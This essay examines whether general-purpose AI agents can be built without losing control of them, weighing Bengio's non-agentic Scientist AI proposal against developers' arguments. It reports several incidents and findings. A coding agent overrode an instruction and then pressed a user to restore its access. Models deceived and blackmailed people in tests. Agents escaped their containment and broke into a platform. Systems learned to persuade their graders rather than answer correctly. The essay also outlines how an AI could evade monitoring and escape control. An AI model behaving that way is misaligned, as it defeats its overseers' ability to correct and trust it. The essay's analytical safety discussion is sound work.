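# Can general-purpose AI agents be built without serious risk of losing control of them?

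## What general-purpose AI agents are, and what losing control of one means

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions, often over many steps, to reach a goal. A general-purpose agent would be able to do this for most of the work that people do. Some of the largest technology companies are trying to build one. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who helped pioneer the methods they use, thinks that building one with those methods is dangerous and that the world can do without one.

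In June 2025, TIME reported on a dispute over AI agents in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025). OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in agents, hoping to create virtual employees who could do practically any human job. The industry calls such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Executives defend the effort by pointing to its possible benefits, which for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, include solving climate change and curing disease. Bengio, who had just launched LawZero, a nonprofit that plans to build a different kind of AI, replied that the executives offer a false choice. He said people can have the rewards of AI without agentic systems, which might escape human control with irreversible consequences. He asked readers to imagine an AI that cures cancer while another version of it goes rogue and makes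 bioweapons that kill billions, and said, "I don't think it's worth it."

That reply contains two separate claims. The first is about whether developers can build general-purpose agents without serious risk of losing control of them, and the second is about whether the cures and the climate solutions depend on having such agents. Someone could think agents dangerous but still want them if nothing else will cure cancer, or think them harmless but unnecessary. Bengio's conclusion requires that agents be both risky and unnecessary. People disagree less than one might expect about whether there is some danger, since in 2023 both Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

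### What makes a system an agent

The most structured definition of agency in this dispute comes from LawZero. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from decision theory, the formal study of choice, in which a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chooses what furthers its interests. It then breaks agency into three pillars.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads there. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no goal if it is trained only to match what its makers observed,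 but it acquires a preference if they arbitrarily give one category double weight. Intelligence, the last pillar, is the ability to acquire and use knowledge efficiently, through learning, memory and reasoning.

Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. Applied to four kinds of system, the scheme gives roughly this picture:

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
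|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Puts out a forecast | None, if its training only fits it to past weather | High on one subject, absent elsewhere |
| Chatbot | Writes text to the person using it | Some: training has pushed it towards answers that people approve of | Broad |
| Coding agent | Reads and edits files, runs programs, often goes online | More: training has rewarded it for getting tasks done | Broad, and strongest in software |
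| General-purpose agent | Whatever a remote employee has: email, accounts, money, other agents to delegate to | High, over long and loosely specified projects | At or near human level in most fields |

The last row describes an ambition. A chatbot can only write, but people read what it writes and act on it, so its affordances are small but not zero. A coding agent may contain the same model as a chatbot and differ only in its scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model specifies. A company can therefore make a system much more agentic without making it more intelligent.

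The term AGI obscures this because it is defined by performance alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which leaves open what the system is allowed to do and whether it has goals. The report separately defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The virtual employee in the TIME article is both. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, depends on separating intelligence from agency. It is designed to keep prediction separate from goals, and would be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as its makers can manage. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk. Their design starts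 from this claim, which is one of the points on which the two sides disagree.

### How developers train an agent

Today's agents acquire their knowledge and their goal-directedness at different stages of training, and Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the order.

Developers begin by pretraining a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They train it to imitate what people have written, along with related images and videos, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network has more encyclopedic knowledge than any single person. Considered purely as a predictor of text, it has no goals by LawZero's definition. But people write to persuade, to coordinate or to get something, and a network that imitates them learns the patterns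 by which they pursue their goals. A scaffold that places such a model in a situation with a goal can make it behave like an agent through imitation alone.

Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses of it:

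- For reasoning, the model learns to write out a private "chain of thought" before it answers, and earns reward when the answer is right. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.
- For acting, the model learns to use software tools and deal with people in order to complete the tasks it is given.
- For approval, it earns reward for behaviour that human raters like, or that another AI system, trained to predict those raters, would score highly.

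Developers alternate between such techniques and testing until the model does what they want. The gains have been large. Booth noted that the best model's score on a test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% by December.

Researchers call the resulting systems goal-seeking because training has shaped them to select actions by their likely effects. Rewards only adjust the network during training, but afterwards the system continues to behave as if they were still coming. Bengio says that "seek" is shorthand, as when one says that a plant seeks sunlight, and that the argument does not require these systems to have experiences. Developers do not necessarily write the goal down. "Whatever the raters approve of" is a vague goal, and a system can achieve it by flattering or deceiving the raters. Bengio told Booth that the process is more like growing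 a plant or an animal than like programming, in that developers supply the conditions and try to steer.

Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour aims at something other than what people intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them more often, but didn't get more answers right. Second, the reward may be sound, but the system may learn the wrong thing from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, so a system could do exactly what its developer wants and still be misaligned with its users or with society.

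### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is much more severe than misalignment, which is common and mostly harmless. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The second half of the definition excludes nearly everything that has gone wrong with agents so far. Booth recounts how an agent made by the coding company Replit ignored an explicit instruction not to edit a file that could break the company's software. Engineers moved the file out of its reach, and the agent then tried to talk the user into giving it access again. This behaviour was clearly misaligned, but it was not loss of control, because the engineers were still able to cut the agent off.

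A loss of control this severe would require three conditions at once. The system must be capable of undermining human control, which would take some combination of long-range planning, deception, evasion of monitoring and the ability to copy itself elsewhere. It must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, either because it is misaligned or because somebody told it to. And people must have given it the opportunity by deploying it with access to important systems, such as power grids or cloud computing, and permission to act on them. A customer service chatbot has little such opportunity, even if it is misaligned. These conditions correspond fairly closely to LawZero's pillars of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which helps to explain why Bengio proposes to reduce the risk by withholding the last two.

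Misuse is a different danger from loss of control. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen is using an AI that is still under human control, whereas no one is directing the rogue AI in Bengio's example. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems among the ways this could happen.

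Ordinary errors also differ from loss of control, because they do not undermine oversight and people can correct them once they notice. Chatbots have cited court precedents that do not exist and have promised bereaved airline passengers a discount that the airline did not offer. Bengio and colleagues class both such errors and loss of control as "malfunctions", because neither requires anyone to intend harm. Agents make errors more harmful, because an agent may have acted on its mistake before anyone looks, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad advice and discard it.

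People can also lose control slowly and passively, by handing so many decisions to AI systems that they are no longer in charge, even though no system resisted them. This passive kind of loss matters for how society adopts AI, but the debate over general-purpose agents is mainly about the active kind.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official assessment of how likely loss of control is. Governments commissioned the series at a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is the main reference work in the dispute over this risk, and its chair, Bengio, is a party to that dispute, although the text states that it does not represent his views. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among its reviewers. It reports that some experts consider outcomes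 as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities in existing systems, but at levels well short of what loss of control would take. Models that misbehaved in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably manage steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

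The evidence behind that verdict is from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them. The Singapore document repeated in August 2026 that current capabilities were insufficient, but it cited the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it adds little independent support. The report based its verdict partly on the finding that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, which has become outdated especially quickly.

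METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the usual measure of task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's "time horizon" as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about five hours for the leading model at the start of the year and about twelve for its successor, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week.

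METR's tasks now extend beyond programming, and models do much worse on the tasks outside it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real research work. It found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

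## The developers' case that agents are the route to cures and climate solutions

When AI executives explain what they are building, they emphasize the benefits that Bengio thinks people can have without agents. Asked to describe the best outcome in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said that in ten years or more AI might cure "maybe all diseases" and help to develop fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. He did not expect people to act together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference to climate change, so he saw no way to solve it except through more technology, some of it developed with AI's help. He compared AI to the cavalry, and said he would be very worried about society if he did not know it was coming.

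If Hassabis is right about climate politics, giving up AI would mean giving up on the climate, but that doesn't show that the AI has to be an agent. He explained the choice of agents only briefly: "We're building agent systems because they'll be more useful." In the same interview, he said his two main worries about AI were misuse and losing control of systems as they become more autonomous and agent-based.

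Hassabis mostly wants AGI to be original. His test is whether it could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he thought AI still couldn't generate hypotheses of that kind. In LawZero's terms, he is asking for more intelligence rather than more agency.

Hassabis's evidence also comes from a system that is not an agent. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he pointed to AlphaFold as the proof of concept. AlphaFold does one kind of task, predicting the shapes of proteins. More than 3 million researchers use its predictions, and it earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. He was applying it at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff, and believed that computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". The company's cancer drugs had not yet reached clinical trials.

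By May 2026 Hassabis was calling agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and said AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. A year earlier he had guessed five to ten years.

### An AI that does a biologist's whole job

The argument that cures require agency comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked as a biologist. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use everything a person working remotely can use, and could operate laboratory equipment through a computer. It "does not just passively answer questions", but takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and completes them as a good employee would. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses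 in a datacenter". Such an AI would score high on all three of LawZero's pillars.

He then asks how much faster science would go. Extra intelligence doesn't help where something else is in short supply, just as hiring pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials must follow the law. Many biologists conclude that AI will not help them much, because it can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data.

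Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He means a virtual biologist, not "merely a tool to analyze data." It would design experiments, run them with lab robots or tell people which ones to run, and invent new ways of measuring things, so it wouldn't be limited to the data it starts with.

His estimate of the speed-up starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He has in mind tools such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines, which arrive at a rate of perhaps one a year. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often:

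- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- The successful projects were often small and short of money, so ingenuity seems to have counted for more than resources.

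Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at once. Amodei guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He thinks clinical trials would also get faster, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The results he considers possible include a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of 150 years.

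All of this is guesswork, as Amodei says himself. His reasons also make a better case for intelligent AI than for autonomous AI. By his account, CRISPR was delayed because nobody had the idea, and a system that only made suggestions might have supplied it. Autonomy matters if there are hundreds of good ideas and too few people to test them. Amodei does believe that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting to be made, but his historical examples are mostly about missed ideas.

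He says much less about the climate. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, which would make it cheaper to limit climate change, but he warns that technology is not the only obstacle. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists nuclear power among the technologies that work well but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. This example counts against Hassabis's hope that technology can make up for slow politics, since nuclear power is an existing low-carbon energy source.

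### OpenAI's plan for automated researchers

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a livestream in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Harvey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the later system would handle entire research projects and not just answer questions.

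OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the full researcher would also be able to set its own research questions. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time rather than useful results, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than such figures do.

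OpenAI is automating AI research, which is only indirectly connected with medicine. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, list three goals for the company: an automated AI researcher, faster science and economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Automated research is meant to make advanced AI better and cheaper, which would then benefit other fields.

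They also give a reason unrelated to cures. They think human researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment, the hard research problem of making AI systems aim at what people intend. Pachocki has since gone further. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Someone who accepts his argument could want agents even if AlphaFold and its successors were enough to cure every disease.

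Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want," and they call it dangerous as well as unfulfilling. In their view, people would keep deciding what is worth doing. Their ambition is narrower than Amodei's, whose virtual biologist would perform or direct nearly everything biologists do, although leaving that decision to people is hard to reconcile with a researcher that sets its own questions.

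### The premises of the argument

Taken together, these statements amount to an argument with five premises, four about benefits and one about risk:

1. A shortage of skilled researchers is the main thing holding back cures and clean energy. (Benefit)
2. Research consists of long chains of actions, such as designing an experiment, running it, finding out what went wrong and trying again. (Benefit)
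3. An AI that only answers questions leaves people to carry out those actions, and they become the bottleneck. (Benefit)
4. People die while they wait for cures, so delay costs lives. (Benefit)
5. Developers can manage the risk by releasing systems step by step and fixing the problems they find. (Risk)

The claim about bottlenecks is the strongest argument for agents in particular. If half the time in a project goes on deciding what to do and half on doing it, an AI that made every decision instantly would only double the project's speed, because people would still need as long as before to do the work. For the project to go ten times faster, the AI would have to do some of that work too.

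The same arithmetic limits how much agents can speed up research. If a tenth of the project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, no agent can make the whole project more than ten times faster unless it shortens the wait. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its own researchers' effort. Its agents still need a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

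Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shares these hopes but doubts that fulfilling them requires so much autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) predicts "medical superintelligence" within a few years and cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040. He wants to achieve this with specialised systems that have "real restrictions on autonomy". He believes this would give people "almost all the benefits of AI" while avoiding the most extreme risks. He is cautious because no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring explanation of how people would contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are.

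Suleyman's main example is a Microsoft system that outscored doctors at diagnosing very difficult cases from a medical journal. This is good evidence that a specialised system can be valuable, but diagnosis applies existing medical knowledge, whereas Amodei hopes for treatments nobody has discovered. Suleyman's systems would also need some ability to act in the world, because he expects AI to manage the design and deployment of new energy technology and to help carry out carbon removal. He accepts that restraint means giving up some capability. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Suleyman's team would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". Suleyman is closer to Bengio than to Amodei on how much agency the benefits require.

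### What a delay would cost

The moral force of the developers' case comes from the people who would die while waiting. Amodei gives percentages rather than a number of deaths, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Assume that cancer kills 10 million people a year worldwide, and that powerful AI would eventually prevent 95% of those deaths, as Amodei thinks possible. Then

deaths caused by delay = yearly deaths × share prevented × years of delay
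= 10 million × 0.95 × 1 = 9.5 million

for a delay of one year. That is about 26,000 people for each day of delay. It makes no difference to the total whether the cures arrive all at once or gradually, as long as the delay moves the whole schedule back by a year.

The calculation assumes that cancer deaths would otherwise stay constant, but Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year without powerful AI. If yearly deaths fell at that rate for the ten years before the cures were due, they would drop to about 8.2 million, and a year's delay would result in about 7.8 million additional deaths. The calculation also assumes that the cures reach everyone, but Amodei himself guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

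A more important assumption is that only agents would produce the cures. If non-agentic AI could prevent 80% of cancer deaths on the same schedule, doing without agents would lead to 1.5 million additional deaths a year instead of 9.5 million. If it could prevent the full 95%, there would be no additional deaths. The argument from delay therefore can't show that agents are necessary, because it already assumes they are.

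It also leaves out any reduction in risk from the delay. 9.5 million is about 0.12% of the 8 billion people alive. If a year of extra work on safety lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. Counting other diseases would raise that threshold, perhaps several times over, and counting future generations would lower it enormously. The argument from delay should therefore persuade someone who puts the risk from agents at one in a million, but it might not persuade someone who puts it at one in ten, provided that waiting would reduce the risk.

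### Whether the risk can be managed along the way

None of these executives says the risk is negligible. Hassabis told Perrigo that its size is unknown, since eminent researchers disagree about it. He thought keeping control might be easier than people had feared, but he wanted researchers to measure the risk and deal with it in advance.

Amodei returned to the subject on 26 January 2026 with an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei rejects the idea that AI can't go rogue because its makers train it to follow instructions. He says models from every major developer have misbehaved in tests, including by deceiving and blackmailing people. But he also rejects the idea that training inevitably makes AI seek power. He thinks that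 idea is plausible but unproven, partly because models absorb many humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

He himself considers misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". In his view, a system that is intelligent, agentic, coherent in its behaviour and hard to control would be enough to create that risk. He proposes four kinds of defence: better training, methods for looking inside models, monitoring with public disclosure, and action across the industry, including legislation. He says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. None of the four defences involves making AI less agentic, although he names agency as part of the danger.

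OpenAI relies more openly on learning by doing. Altman and Pachocki say the company has recently been deploying systems, seeing how people use them and continuing towards a safe AGI. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and it promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. It has already done so once. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

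A later episode suggests that such measures may slow one model without slowing the company. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity.

The developers also disagree about slowing down together. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Amodei thinks stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable, because others would carry on. He would instead deny advanced chips to authoritarian countries and use the years gained to build more carefully.

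Releasing systems step by step works well for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but loss of control is by definition not one of these. Amodei concedes part of this difficulty when he writes that training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. He thinks these traps are especially likely to appear when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will then have many more ways to act, including new ways to deceive the people checking them.

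## The case that such agents need not be built

Amodei wants to deal with the hidden traps in training by building agents more carefully. Bengio worries about the same traps but concludes that companies should build something other than agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and eleven colleagues argue that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results only if it were an agent. Much of what people want from AI is understanding, and a system can understand the world without pursuing goals in it. People could therefore have many of the benefits of AI without that risk.

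### Why a catastrophe would take an agent

An AI that is not an agent can still kill people, for instance by recommending the wrong dose of a drug. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that a small mistake might cause one death, but eliminating humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period. Random errors would not produce such a sequence, because something has to keep choosing actions that lead to that outcome and find new ones when people interfere. Bengio said that all the scenarios for loss of control involve AI that seeks goals.

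Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the three pillars of agency would deal with most kinds of loss of control. For example, a completely paralysed person can be brilliant and still change nothing in the world. Their design restricts both affordances and goals, so that if one restriction fails, the other still applies.

Bengio thinks it very unlikely that anyone will stop AI from becoming more capable. He therefore focuses on AI's intentions, which he thinks researchers can still change, instead of trying to limit its intelligence.

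Developers could also keep the goals and try to make them good. Bengio and his co-authors reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people switching it off. They doubt that people could strike a lasting bargain with such an agent. Bargains between human groups tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that balance would disappear if one side were far more capable. They think an invasive species is the closest comparison. A predator would starve if it wiped out its prey, but an invader competes with native species for the same niche, and companies are explicitly designing AI to do what people do.

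This argument depends on being able to tell agents from other AI systems. In the comments on an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader objected that the paper distinguishes the two too sharply. Suppose somebody trains an AI to grade chess moves by quality. It is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player, without any internal change, once somebody plays whichever move it grades highest.

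Another commenter answered with a scale that ranks systems' danger by how developers train them. An AI at the dangerous end learns from a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. Today's language models are much lower on the scale because their reinforcement learning, though it rewards outcomes, uses shorter tasks that are less connected to the outside world. At the safe end, the training score depends only on the system's output, not on its effects on the world.

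This is a better version of the claim than the paper's because it explains why a weather model is safer than a trading bot without relying on their labels. But it covers only the danger that training creates, and a system that is safe by this measure can still become part of an agent later. Bengio and his co-authors admit this. A user might unintentionally turn their AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting back what happened.

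### What people could have without one

Science is Bengio's main example of a benefit that needs understanding more than action. Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists collect data, think of theories that would explain it, and design experiments that produce more data to tell the theories apart. They argue that an AI without goals can do the thinking in this cycle, including choosing the experiments, which may seem to be the part that most needs an agent.

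Their method is to rank experiments by information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the theories now − expected uncertainty after the experiment

Suppose there are two equally likely explanations for why a drug fails. An experiment provides no information about which is correct if both predict the same result. If one predicts with certainty that the treated cells will die and the other that they will survive, the result shows which is correct and provides one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If each prediction is only 90% reliable, the experiment provides about half a bit on average. An AI can calculate these figures from the probabilities alone, without preferring one result to the other.

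In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) hopes for advances such as a cure for a chronic disease, a new life-saving drug, and a room-temperature superconductor. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* reports that he also expects non-agentic AI to help with climate problems.

In the basic version of the cycle, people still run or simulate the experiments, so the cycle does not remove the bottleneck that the developers complain about. The paper does allow some automation by narrow agents, such as one that drives a car or operates a robotic apparatus for drug discovery, if they know little outside their field and can act only within it. A separate non-agentic AI could check their actions for harm. Bengio therefore did not oppose all agents, and a laboratory that followed his 2025 advice might use many of them.

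It would not contain Amodei's virtual biologist, and an office run on the same advice would have no virtual employees. The charge of a "false choice" is therefore more convincing for the benefits that executives mention in public than for the benefits that customers pay for. A cure is valuable however people find it, but a firm that wants its invoices processed gains little from a system that only helps it understand them. Bengio has called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", according to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He also wrote in his own essay that AI's potential to help humanity grows with its agency as well as its capabilities. He claims only that people can have many of the benefits without general-purpose agents.

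### How small a chance of disaster is too much

When Bengio compared a cure for cancer with bioweapons that kill billions, he did not say how likely the bioweapons were, and he prefers not to give such estimates. In a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put the chance of doom at 20% in 2023. Bengio declined to update the figure because there are no scientific data from which to calculate it. But he said that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

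Bengio relies on the precautionary principle, which he applies where the possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. He and his colleagues point out that scientists already follow it with geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate) and with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They add that in recent surveys many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) above 10%.

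Bengio has used this principle to ask for different things. The paper suggests that people should first make sure their experiments will not endanger humanity. Taken literally, that would stop work on the most advanced agents, since nobody can currently be sure of this. In the interview, he said precaution meant investing much more in safety research and giving companies stronger incentives to behave well, which Amodei could agree to while continuing to build agents.

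The stronger demand has a price, which the earlier illustration put at 9.5 million cancer deaths for each year of delay. With 8 billion people alive, the longest delay worth accepting in order to avoid a given chance of extinction is

years of delay = chance of extinction × 8 billion ÷ 9.5 million

| Chance that agents kill everyone | Average number of deaths | Delay in cancer cures that costs as many lives |
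|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 10 months |
| 1% | 80 million | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 800 million | 84 years |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | about 760 years |

Bengio gave 0.1%, 1% and 90% as examples of what the probability might be. Across that range, the time to wait varies from less than a year to several centuries, so we can't decide how long to wait just by saying that we don't know the probability.

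If one counts only the people alive today, whether a 1% risk of extinction is acceptable depends on how long doing without agents would delay the cures. A two-year delay would lead to 19 million deaths, far fewer than the 80 million expected on average from a 1% chance of extinction. A twenty-year delay would lead to 190 million, so taking the risk would look better than waiting. To reject the risk even then, Bengio needs a further premise. He could give weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, hold that nobody should stake everything on one bet even at good odds, or argue that non-agentic AI would find the cures nearly as soon, which is the false-choice argument again. His case for precaution is therefore much stronger if he is right that non-agentic AI can deliver the benefits.

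The table also assumes that giving up agents removes the whole risk. If one company gives them up and its rivals don't, its delay may reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%. The reasoning therefore applies better to governments acting together than to a single firm. Bengio and his co-authors see international coordination as the only way out of the race, and they hope that a safe source of benefits would make it easier to agree on.

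Caution can also be a reason to build agents. Wiblin said he would accept a little more risk than Bengio because AI would help reduce other dangers. The 2025 paper similarly suggests that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. The best reply is that waiting is easier to undo than building. People can still build agents later, with whatever they have learned in the meantime, although the delay would not help those who die before then.

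Bengio does not insist on zero risk. He told Wiblin that a system near superintelligence should have about a 99.999% chance of not turning deceptive. If every failure killed everyone, the remaining 1 in 100,000 chance would still mean 80,000 deaths on average. His remark about 1% is best read as rejecting the odds he thinks companies now accept.

Wiblin also put to Bengio the reasoning of many safety researchers who work on present-day systems. If the chance of disaster is 50% and simple patches can bring it down to 10%, the patches are worth four times as much as a perfect design that removes the last ten points. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the patches work. Bengio expects increasingly clever AI to keep finding ways around them, though he admits he can't guarantee it. He wants people to try both, and says his own approach would cost a fraction of what companies now spend.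 Even if the patches work, removing the last ten points would, by the table, be worth waiting 84 years for a cure for cancer.

### From avoiding agents to building safe ones

In June 2025 Bengio presented non-agentic AI as a way to advance science "without rolling the dice on agentic AI systems", as Booth paraphrased him. Goldman reported that by January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin", and he envisaged building more capable systems on top of an honest core that had no goals. By May he was saying that the core could become an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that the next step, after using it to check other companies' agents, was to design an agent "that has the same kind of safety guarantees".

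The core of the system would be the Predictor from Scientist AI, a design that separates prediction from goals. The Predictor would estimate the probability that a possible action both achieves what the user wants and meets a safety goal. A system that used those estimates to choose its actions would be an agent. Wiblin recalled that people had criticized the original plan because they thought it made it too easy to turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, which Bengio is now counting on.

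Bengio says the confusion is partly his own fault, because he could have explained the idea better. His earlier statements partly support this. He opened his April 2025 talk by suggesting that non-agentic AI might be a path to safe agents, and the February paper proposed a Scientist AI turned into an agent as a good starting point for stronger guarantees. But the paper left open whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent was possible, and ended by urging people to develop general AI systems "that are not fully-formed agents". Bengio now believes such an agent is possible, and attributes this mostly to about eight months of mathematical work.

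In his new position, Bengio concedes two points to critics. The first is that the world wants agents, as he told Wiblin when asked about the change. A safety plan that ignores this demand may not be adopted. The second is the chess objection. If a little code can turn a predictor into an agent, the whole system can pursue goals even when the predictor has none.

It also changes what Bengio's case depends on. In 2025 he could say that a system without goals has no reason to resist people. That argument is easy to understand, and plausible even to someone who distrusts the mathematics. A safe agent does pursue goals, so its safety has to come from a proof and from engineers meeting the conditions of that proof. Nobody has built such an agent, and Bengio expects it to take years rather than months. Getting the full guarantees would require training a large model from scratch, which would cost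 far more than LawZero could afford. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when he spoke. Until then, a company that wants a general-purpose agent has the same choice he described in 2025, which is to build it by present methods or wait.

He still objects to those methods. He once showed a meeting of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". He meant reinforcement learning that rewards an AI for achieving things in the world, which he thinks produces goals that nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which gives the formal arguments for his design, requires that training not select a Predictor by the consequences of using its predictions. He also still considers it reckless to let an AI that people can't trust design the next generation of AI, since it could plant hidden weaknesses in the code.

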